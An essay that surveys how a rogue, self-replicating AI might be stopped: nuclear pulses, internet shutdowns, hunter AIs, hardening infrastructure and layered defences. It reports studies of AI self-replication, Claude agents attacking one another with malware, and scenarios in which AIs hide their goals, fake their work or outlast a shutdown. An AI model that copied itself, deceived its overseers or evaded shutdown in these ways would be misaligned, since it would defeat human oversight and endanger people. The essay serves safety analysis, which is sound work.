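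Once robots could do everything, how fast they multiplied would matter most. An AI that started with 1,000 robots and doubled the number every year would have a billion after about 20 years, leaving people a long time to notice and respond. If the number doubled every month, reaching a billion would take about 20 months. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because today's robots still come from factories and supply chains that need people at every stage.

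An AI that lost all human help in late 2026 would therefore eventually stop working. But companies will keep building robots that could keep it running without people, because those robots save money. People could stop and reconsider each time a new machine takes over mending power lines or running a mine, but the company buying it will see only a cheaper way to do the job. A maximiser could wait until people had built the robots that would replace them.

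## Could it be stopped after it had spread across the world?

If an AI had copied itself to machines in dozens of countries, nobody could list them all, and switching off the known ones would leave the rest running. People would have to attack every copy at once, or at least stop the copies from multiplying while hunting them down.

Vermeer's 2025 paper for RAND examined three ways to stop such an AI: a nuclear explosion in space that damages electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and software that attacks the AI. He chose them because each might reach the whole world and the United States might be able to use them quickly, without first negotiating with other countries. He left out microwave weapons and strikes on power stations and data centres, which would be hard to carry out globally. Governments might still threaten such strikes to deter a rival's project.

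Vermeer considered an especially dangerous AI, one that threatens a catastrophe soon and can keep itself running without people. An AI that still needed people would be easier to stop.

### How far could an AI spread?

Palisade Research, an American organisation, found that AI models could break into computers, copy themselves, and use the new copies to attack more machines. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), this was the first known demonstration of an AI replicating by itself.

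Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), then asked whether an AI could spread without using data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they found that small models could already carry out many of the necessary steps, but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their usual rate, they would match the stronger model by the end of 2026, and might soon afterwards be able to spread across cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double within days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in about two months.

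Other specialists disagreed about how worrying Anthropic's warning was, according to *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research interesting but detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a computer worm that could improvise new ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the chance of an AI spreading by itself was not zero, but nobody yet knew how large it was.

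Dario Amodei has warned that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports an objection from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who said that the cleverest models need massive data centres just to run and that very few places in the world could host them.

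Thickstun's point still holds for the largest models. A small model might spread to millions of devices, but it probably couldn't work out how to run a mine or design a robot. A model as capable as today's best could run in far fewer places, though it might rent one, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, pointed out to Ortutay. The cloud company wouldn't know who its customer was. A maximiser could use both methods, with a few full copies in rented data centres and many simpler helpers elsewhere. Finding the full copies would then do far more good than removing the helpers from the same number of TV boxes.

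### A nuclear pulse in space

One way to try to destroy the computers a rogue AI runs on would be to explode a nuclear warhead in space. The explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, causing sudden surges of voltage in wires on the ground. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes a 1962 American test, Starfish Prime, that knocked out streetlights and telephones in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away.

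At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, which could be enough to destroy the small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more energy. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb makes little difference to the peak strength.

Ordinary buildings offer considerable protection. Inside a windowless building with metal walls, the field would be about a tenth as strong, so the same wire would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and brick block less of the field, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have built-in static protection. Vermeer concluded that nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The large buildings that house AI chips may be among the better shielded, so a pulse could do more harm to people's phones and home computers than to the AI.

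A slower part of the same pulse can damage power lines and transformers, so an attack might stop the AI by cutting off its electricity. The AI wouldn't stop immediately. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Their generators would eventually run out of fuel, but so would those at hospitals and water pumps, and an AI of the kind Vermeer describes might restore its own power before people restored theirs.

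An attack would also take a lot of warheads. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and a much weaker one over a wider area. From this Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

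The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the first few would have some warning of the rest.

Other nuclear powers might respond with their own weapons, since an American attack on their electronics would look like the beginning of a nuclear war. The United States would have to convince them of its real intentions, which would be difficult in any case and harder if the AI could forge messages or interfere with communications.

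The attack also has to hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight it. Suppose people have a 20% chance of defeating the AI by other means. A pulse has a 10% chance of destroying it outright, but if the pulse fails, the loss of power and communications cuts their remaining chance from 20% to 5%. Their total chance after using the pulse is:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 14.5%

They would do better not to use the pulse. But if their chance by other means were only 5%, and a failed pulse would cut it to 1%, using the pulse would raise their total chance to 10.9%. Both estimates leave out the risk of nuclear retaliation, which would make the pulse less attractive. It could therefore make sense only when their other options were nearly hopeless.

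A pulse would rarely be the right weapon. If people know where the AI is running, they can usually cut the power to those buildings with much less damage. If they don't know, they have to attack an enormous area and hope the AI is inside it. A possible exception is a known data centre in a country that refuses to cooperate, but if that country has nuclear weapons, it may well use them in response.

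### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. The existing copies would remain, but people would have time to remove them some other way.

The internet has no central switch, because its engineers designed it to keep working when parts fail. Vermeer considered interrupting it at the routing system, the name system and the physical links.

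The internet's routing system connects about 200,000 separately run networks, which constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A group of large backbone companies links the rest together. If all of these companies stopped sharing their routes at once, nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. A routing error caused a massive Facebook outage in 2021, according to Vox.

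Cutting everyone off from the internet by changing its routes would require controlling almost all the backbone companies at once. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list. Automatic monitoring systems would probably detect the change and try to reverse it. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks and machines it already controlled.

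The American government might have more success cutting its own country off from the rest of the world, since it would need cooperation only from companies based there. This could protect the United States from an AI spreading elsewhere, but not if copies were already inside the country.

The domain name system turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States and its allies might be able to shut the root servers down quickly, though they would have to shut down nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would probably continue to work for about a day.

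Even a complete shutdown of the internet's domain name system might hardly affect the AI, which could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. Vermeer calls the name system "a solution to a human problem". People would lose their websites and much of their email.

Cutting the internet's physical links would be harder for the AI to get around. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and over 600 are active or planned. Networks also exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, a few of which handle a large share of it. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest sites and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But satellites, private cables and connections within each country would remain. Cutting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree.

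A partial shutdown would slow the AI's copying much more than its planning. Suppose the AI's weights fill one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could move a complete copy in about 13 minutes, and a 100-megabit-per-second link would need about 22 hours. A page of instructions would take less than a second on either. The copies would also need fewer instructions than a human army, because they all have the same goal and could have agreed on a plan before the shutdown.

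Meanwhile, people would have to fight the AI without their usual means of communication. Banks, traffic control, emergency services, the armed forces and many factories depend on the internet. In 2024, one faulty software update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. A global internet shutdown would be far worse, and it would have to continue until people had removed the AI from every machine, or at least enough of them. If they reconnected too early, any remaining copies of the AI would start spreading again.

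### Software that attacks the AI

Vermeer thought the third option, using software against the AI, was highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two. It would also do the least damage to power stations, cables and other equipment people need.

One version is a program that spreads from machine to machine and uses up their processing power on pointless calculations. Vermeer calls these programs "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. If one took 90% of a computer's processing power, an AI on that computer would have to share the remaining 10% with the computer's owner.

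The vermin would have to break into machines that the AI might already have secured, and change themselves quickly enough that it couldn't delete them all. People would also want a kill switch to remove the vermin afterwards, but the AI might find it and use it first. Vermeer suggests that in a severe enough crisis people might leave the kill switch out. They might then defeat the AI but be left with computers full of software that nobody could remove. That would be a disaster for the economy, but much better than human extinction.

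The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would track down the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter would need to get into the same machines and beat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control. These requirements conflict. If the hunter has to ask permission before each step, the rogue AI may have moved on before anybody answers. If the hunter can act, change its plans and spread without permission, people have released a second powerful AI that they might not be able to stop. Vermeer says it is unclear whether a hunter could be both strong enough and safe enough, and that it may be impossible.

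Vox compares the idea to the cane toads that Australia introduced in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles but killed many other animals, and the damage is still spreading.

The hunter might have a large advantage in computing power. The rogue AI would have to steal or secretly rent its computers, while governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centres. If a hijacked household device did a ten-thousandth of the work of a data-centre chip, a million such devices would equal only 100 chips, and a single large data centre has many thousands. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control, as long as more computing power makes an AI more capable.

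A superintelligence might use its limited computing power much better than an AI built to hunt it down could. But the hunter would have a narrower job. Chess programs beat the best human players without being good at anything else, and a program that was exceptionally good at finding and deleting one AI might not need to match it at everything. Chess has fixed rules, though, while the rogue AI could change its code, disguise itself as ordinary software or trick the hunter into attacking hospitals.

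Some people expect that only another superintelligence could stop a maximiser that had spread across the world. The essay *Option control* calls this the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis, where SI stands for superintelligent. If this is true, people would have to build a superintelligence they could trust before the emergency began. A developer who could do that would already have solved most of the problem of making AI safe, but the trusted superintelligence could still be useful because a less careful developer might release a maximiser. Nate Soares broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions, but told Vox that he was even more sceptical about using AI to control AI.

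*Environments for killing AIs*, a forum post on AI safety, accepts that killing a rogue AI may be impossible today and proposes changing the conditions beforehand so that several AIs on the internet watch one another. They would agree not to improve themselves as fast as they could, and if one broke the agreement, the others would form a "posse" and attack it.

Other AIs would have a selfish reason to stop a paperclip maximiser, since it would leave them nothing if it took over the world. But that wouldn't give them a reason to protect people. An AI that wanted staples and another that wanted postage stamps might stop the maximiser together and then divide the Earth between them. People would be safe only if enough of these AIs cared about them or still had to obey them.

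Fights between AIs can also start by accident. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting tasks on shared software, and they attacked one another with self-replicating malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anybody who releases hunters on the internet would have to make sure the hunters didn't attack each other or other companies' AI agents.

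### Combining the three

Vermeer proposes first using tool AI to attack the rogue AI, then shutting down the internet to limit its spread, and using a nuclear pulse only as a last resort.

The first two could work well together, because an internet shutdown slows the spread without removing anything, while a hunter removes copies but may not keep up with new ones. Suppose the AI is on a million machines and people manage to clean 10% of the infected ones each day. The result depends on how fast the AI can still spread:

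| How fast the AI would spread without cleaning | Infected machines after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 days | 43 million |
| Doubling every 30 days | 85,000 |
| No further spread | 42,000 |

A partial internet shutdown can therefore still be useful. If it only lengthened the AI's doubling time from three days to 30, a rate of cleaning that had been far too slow would start to outpace the AI's spread. Vermeer treats the shutdown's incompleteness as a serious weakness, which it is if nobody can remove the AI, but a partial shutdown might be enough with a hunter that works.

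The order and timing would be difficult to get right. If people cut the connections too soon, their hunter couldn't reach the infected machines, and technicians would have to clean them in person. The table also assumes that people can find the infected machines. Even if they cleaned 10% of the remaining machines each day and the infection stopped spreading, going from a million infected machines to less than one would take more than four months. A maximiser could leave a few copies in storage that was switched off, where no hunter would find them, and wait for the internet to return.

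Adding more layers also helps less than it might seem to, because the plans are not independent. If three plans were independent and each had a 10% chance of working, there would be a 27% chance that at least one did. But an AI clever enough to defeat the hunter would probably also be clever enough to communicate during a shutdown, and a nuclear pulse might destroy the data centres that the hunter runs on. Vermeer acknowledges that even the combination might fail.

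All three options also assume that people still control their governments and armed forces, and that the AI hasn't prepared countermeasures. Vox points out that if people know how bad their options are, the AI will probably know too. Vermeer's paper is public, so a maximiser could read it.

Vermeer ended with three conclusions. The existing tools would probably not work against an AI that had spread around the world, so somebody should look for better ones. Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because action by one country alone at short notice is risky and unlikely to be enough. Prevention matters most, because there may be no way to stop such an AI once it has spread.

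The second conclusion is more hopeful than it seems, because Vermeer considered only what the United States could do quickly by itself, which ruled out the less destructive plans. If 50 governments had already agreed on how to recognise a rogue AI and whom to call, each could switch off the infected data centres in its own territory while leaving hospitals connected. They would still miss some copies, and some countries wouldn't join, but they could shut down most of the large computers an advanced AI needs without blowing anything up.

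Vermeer doesn't think the most extreme form of the situation is likely, but he told Vox that if it arose, "we have only bad options left to us." He told Hall that local measures could be enough for the much smaller incidents that have happened so far.

### Hardening the world in advance

Before any AI escapes, people could also make the world harder to attack. This would reduce the number of machines an AI could take over and the damage it could do with them.

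The first benefit of securing machines resembles that of vaccination. Suppose each copy of an AI infects two more machines, on average, before somebody deletes it. If more than half of the machines it would otherwise have infected are secure, each copy produces less than one successor on average, and the outbreak dies out. If each copy would infect ten more, more than 90% of the machines would have to be secure. So people don't have to protect every device, but they have to protect a very large share of them if the AI spreads quickly. A clever AI would also look for new weaknesses, so secure machines might not stay secure.

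Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that some defences could work against a superintelligence because they depend on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. They summarise a RAND report in which two people, Alice and Bob, send each other a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their secret keys off the network, shield their equipment from radio signals, and use codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message.

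The one-time pad works because every possible message of the same length fits the coded one equally well. Suppose Alice sends Bob a four-letter word, shifting each letter along the alphabet by its own random amount. Each of the 456,976 (26⁴) possible sets of shifts turns the coded letters back into a different string. One set gives STOP and another gives WAIT. A superintelligence could try them all and still not know which word Alice sent. It would have to steal the pad, or persuade Alice or Bob to reveal the message.

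Such codes could help in the emergencies that Vermeer's other paper describes. If officials in several countries had exchanged one-time pads on paper beforehand, they could send secret messages about a shutdown even if an AI was listening to every radio channel. They would also have to guard against forgery and jamming, and they could use each pad only once.

How easily an AI could persuade people is harder to calculate. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve an important action, because an AI can't be certain of persuading any of them, and each attempt may expose it. If it had a 10% chance of persuading each of five people independently, its chance of persuading all five would be one in 100,000. That chance would be much higher if the same false story convinced them all, so they should have different sources of information.

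*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report, supports the idea but argues that the proposed safeguards are weak. Isolating a computer from the internet didn't stop Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. A shielded room doesn't help if the AI persuades somebody to open the door, and limits on how much data can leave a building may fail if the AI needs to send only a little. People have already defeated several of these measures, so the reply argues that there is no reason to expect them to stop a superintelligence.

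This is a fair criticism of the RAND report's suggestion that many existing safeguards might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent AI. It is less damaging to the more modest claim in Vermeer and Heitzenrater's summary, that such defences would slow the AI down and make it more likely that somebody notices it. But a delay helps only if people can use the time, and once an AI has spread around the world, there may be little they can still do.

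The reply's more serious objection is that there is too much to protect. An AI might kill 1% of the world's population to show what it could do and frighten everybody else into obeying. It could use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, poison food and water, or use hacked cars as weapons. Securing all of this could take many years, which would be too slow if AI improved rapidly. Secure code and locked doors also wouldn't protect people from a weapon based on science they hadn't discovered.

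Hardening is also slow because the weakest organisations often have the least money. A company like Google can repair its software quickly, but Ortutay reports that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years. Governments would probably have to pay for much of the work. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends making critical infrastructure more resilient and using AI responsibly to defend it. Players in RAND's crisis exercise also wanted stronger infrastructure.

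Hardening is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on who built the AI or whether they were careful. A box or an off switch protects people only from the AI that has one, while a secure water system is safer from every AI, including one that a criminal has downloaded and modified. It is also safer from human hackers, so a government could justify the cost without believing in paperclip maximisers.

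Hardening would also make some of the desperate measures less harmful. If hospitals could work for a month without the internet, and staff could run water pumps by hand, a government could order an internet shutdown much earlier in a crisis. Under the rule for when a shutdown is worth the harm it does, a country that halved that harm could act at half the probability of disaster. If the number of copies doubled every three days, acting two weeks earlier would mean facing about one twenty-fifth as many.

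## Would a cleverer opponent defeat every plan?

One objection to almost every plan for stopping a paperclip maximiser is that a superintelligence can think of any plan people can, and can work out how to defeat it.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes a version of this argument to four speakers. They held that a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so people can't control it or negotiate with it. Applied to safety plans, the argument needs three premises:

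1. A superintelligence can foresee any plan people might make.
2. Every plan has a countermeasure.
3. The superintelligence can find the countermeasure and carry it out in time.

A superintelligence would probably foresee most plans. People could make their choice of plan unpredictable by rolling dice, but the AI could still prepare for every option on their list.

The claim that every plan has a countermeasure is much more doubtful. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, because the game is too simple for extra intelligence to help. Similarly, a superintelligence on an isolated computer might know exactly how its operators would cut the power and still have no way to stop them, unless it could talk them out of it.

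### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People who doubt that an AI could defeat humanity often ask how it would win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, answers with the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than people do. A weaker player can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. So failing to think of an AI's winning move is no evidence that it lacks one.

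That is right about the moves, but the prediction about the winner assumes a fair starting position. It also relies on a long record of past games, and no such record exists for superintelligences fighting humanity. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions the book leaves open.

Chess players can test how far skill makes up for a bad position by removing some of the stronger side's pieces. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* discusses an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish, starting without its queen, could not reliably beat an amateur. But Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so it doesn't set traps. Programmers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, to exploit human mistakes, and these do far better.

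Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results for a version that starts without one of its rooks:

| Time for each player | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

Leela's opponents in the fast games were among the world's top 50 grandmasters. Its opponents in the slow games were much weaker, and would normally score about 4% of the points against grandmasters of that strength. With more time to think, the weaker players did slightly better against Leela than the grandmasters had. If the same is true outside chess, anything that slows a conflict down should help the less intelligent side.

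The size of the handicap matters too. When Leela gives up its queen and its opponent gives up only a knight, strong grandmasters can beat it in fast games but ordinary grandmasters can't, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026).

People can easily overestimate how safe an advantage makes them. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* calculated that losing its queen would reduce the chess program AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, so that a grandmaster would reliably crush it. A version of the chess program Leela trained to play without its queen has since reached ratings between 2000 and 2900 on the chess site Lichess, depending on the speed of the games. The rating scales differ, but the calculation left out how much a program could gain by learning what mistakes people make.

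A few blind spots in a cleverer opponent would not necessarily save the weaker side. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a drawn chess position that Stockfish wrongly judged to be winning. Stockfish still beats people easily, because such positions seldom decide a game.

A maximiser would have two advantages that a chess program lacks. It wouldn't have to take turns, so if it thought faster than people it could act many times before they responded. It could also delay the conflict by behaving well until its position improved, whereas a chess program has to start without its queen if the organisers say so.

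### What intelligence can't replace

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that AI will go well beyond human intelligence but says a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and mathematics would still limit it. For example, there is a limit to how much any mind can learn from a given amount of data.

A lack of information can severely limit prediction. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise would then extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A superintelligence could make better use of the measurements it had, but it couldn't work out next year's weather from them. Human politics may be similarly hard to predict far ahead, so a takeover plan that needed a hundred events to happen in the right order would be fragile even if a superintelligence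 designed it. A sensible maximiser would prefer a plan that still worked when some of the maximiser's predictions were wrong.

Time and materials also limit a cleverer opponent. A brilliant chemist needs fewer experiments than a mediocre one but still has to wait for each reaction to finish, and a brilliant engineer still needs steel to build a factory.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* suggests that it would be hard to outthink a missile flying towards a server farm at 800 km/h. A missile launched from 400 kilometres away would take half an hour to arrive, long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere over a fast connection. If people cut the cables first, the AI would lose that option, however clever it was.

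The argument from superior intelligence doesn't prove that every plan would fail. It is strongest against plans that depend on the AI missing something or on people not being fooled, and weakest against plans that leave the AI with no means to respond.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, because there would be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

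The comparison may understate how much work the copies could do. A copy running all year would work 8,760 hours, compared with roughly 2,000 for a full-time employee. At a human pace, 300 million copies would do as much work as about 1.3 billion employees. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down most of the AI copies by attacking the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters" safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or take over a company's servers while faking evidence that they were doing their jobs. Having several competing AI companies wouldn't help if the AIs all cooperated against people. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions also have them and can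 still break out quickly once enough people see a chance of winning.

All this assumes that the AIs work together. Copies of a paperclip maximiser probably would, because they would all have the same goal. AIs from different companies might not, and even copies of one Claude model attacked each other when Anthropic gave them conflicting tasks.

The argument also depends on timing. On the first day, hundreds of millions of copies would need a huge amount of equipment in data centres that people could find and disconnect. A few years later, companies might have put the same AI in charge of factories, vehicles and weapons because it was profitable. That many copies would then be much more dangerous, even if the AI were no cleverer.

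### Would it dare to build something stronger?

The economist Joshua Gans is more hopeful. He argues that a maximiser's intelligence should make it as wary as people are of building a more powerful AI with different goals.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a "jungle" economy, in which the strong take whatever they want from the weak. The maximiser starts with no power and has to acquire it. The argument goes as follows:

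1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. To gain power, the maximiser would have to switch on an AI that specialised in gaining power.
3. That AI would soon be stronger than the maximiser, and would want every resource for itself.
4. It would take the maximiser's resources and give nothing back.

A maximiser clever enough to foresee this would never switch on the power-seeking AI. It could still improve its methods of making paperclips, but it wouldn't become strong enough to take over the world.

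The conclusion depends heavily on the first step, and Gans acknowledges that it fails if an AI can simply improve itself or can be certain of controlling the AIs it builds. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that somebody builds to seek power, which Gans considers the greater risk.

The maximiser might also be able to give its successor the same goal. *AI and the paperclip problem* argues that copying a "make paperclips" line of code would be much easier than turning human values into code. One commenter replied that the goal might not be in a separate piece of code that the AI could copy. This is a good point about today's models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands.

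Even so, the maximiser wouldn't need to be confident of success. Suppose it would make a million paperclips by staying in its factory, and 10¹⁵ if it built a stronger successor that kept its goal. If the successor had a different goal, it would make none. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of keeping the goal is above:

1,000,000 ÷ 10¹⁵ = one in a billion

People can be more careful than a maximiser. A researcher who isn't sure how to make an AI safe can ask for help or wait for somebody else to solve the problem. A maximiser has less to gain from waiting for others, because it can't expect anybody else to build a paperclip-making superintelligence.

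The law professor Peter Salib makes a broader version of the argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He drops Gans's two assumptions and argues that an AI has reason to fear a more capable version of itself, however it creates one. Suppose the original AI values only the paperclips it makes itself. A cleverer AI with a copy of that goal would value only its own paperclips, and the two would compete for steel. Salib adds that an AI that rewrote its own code might change its goal by accident, and the new version wouldn't want to change back.

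The competition for steel wouldn't arise if the maximiser wanted paperclips to exist no matter who made them. It might still change its goal by accident, but the one-in-a-billion calculation applies to that risk too.

Salib predicted that if AIs could decide, progress would pause near human level until they could build successors that shared their goals. Progress hasn't paused so far, even though Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research. This isn't a fair test of the prediction, because Claude works under human supervision and hasn't shown that it has a goal of its own to protect.

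If Gans and Salib were right, people would face a weaker opponent, but it might still be dangerous. A maximiser that avoided building a cleverer AI could still run hundreds of millions of exact copies of itself, as in Karnofsky's argument.

### Do several weak plans make a strong one?

People wouldn't have to rely on a single plan. Suppose they have five layers of defence, each of which stops 80% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail is:

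0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the opponent is clever enough to beat all five, and that otherwise the layers work as before. The total chance of failure is:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.00032) = about 10.03%

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the opponent that can beat all five layers. Raising each layer's success rate from 80% to 99% would therefore still leave the total risk at about 10%. Adding a sixth layer with a 50% chance of stopping that opponent would cut the total to about 5%.

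In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the ten are no better than one of them, and worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a developer's refusal to accept a less useful product. They tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. They recommend more research on methods that fail in different conditions, even if they are less reliable on their own. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, such as Thornley's agents with no preference about when to stop, in case resistance to shutdown becomes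 a serious problem.

Using AI to guard AI can create a weakness of this kind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if models from one family write, defend and test a program, they may all miss the same flaw. A company that used copies of a maximiser to watch the maximiser would have a worse problem, because the guards would share its goal.

Off switches, official shutdown orders and strikes by workers also share a weakness, because they all depend on somebody noticing the danger. A maximiser could therefore get past all three just by hiding its goal. Strict isolation and limits on training don't depend on detecting its deception, so they add more protection than another test or another person with a switch. RAND proposes layering its emergency measures, but these are less varied, since people would use them only after recognising the danger.

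### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat the whole question as a set of layers. They ask how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years, and describe four ways:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
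- *Oversight.* Some powerful AIs do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count AIs taking political control while leaving people free in their private lives.

The argument that a cleverer opponent would defeat every plan applies most directly to oversight, because only oversight requires people to keep defeating a superintelligence that is working against them. In the two plateau stories, nobody ever builds such an opponent.

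The other stories have different difficulties. A technical plateau would have to last despite enormous investment. Advocates of a ban would have to persuade rival countries to give up something valuable before a disaster had convinced them. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources, and if a company's AI left for space and left humanity alone, the company would probably build another one.

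Oversight also has to work for a very long time. If the chance of a fatal mistake were 0.1% each year, the chance of at least one such mistake over 1,000 years would be about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a yearly risk of about 0.005%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could achieve this, because every safety system eventually depends on something fallible, such as a programmer or a physical switch.

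Their method is to estimate each story's chance of success, assuming that the stories above it in the list have failed. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives the chance of destruction. They work through several sets of opinions:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in bans | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
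| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, which makes the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction 6,561 times the optimist's. Both estimates depend on the opinions behind them and can't establish whose opinions are right. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone 80% sure of a plateau would need to see a 75% chance that alignment or oversight would work to bring the risk down to 5%.

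Multiplying the figures is valid even if the layers share weaknesses, but only if each estimate assumes that the earlier layers have failed. This is hard to do because those failures can change the later odds. If companies have ignored every proposal for a ban, for example, they may also be careless about alignment, so an estimate of alignment's chance of success that seems reasonable today could be too high.

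The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list is incomplete, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. For example, many superintelligences might exist, and those that cared about people might restrain the rest. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story but doubt that the missing stories change the total much. They compare their method with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, because the friend could stay away for some other reason but is unlikely to.

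Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that powerful AIs would engage in destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often want incompatible things without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other partly because they have comparable power, while people may be unable to threaten a superintelligence. This answer is strong for a paperclip maximiser, but an AI that gave human welfare even a little weight might not need deterring.

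### Could safety measures make things worse?

*AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, presents an argument that safety measures could be harmful. In its example, a climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

The version for AI has four premises:

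1. A serious AI failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

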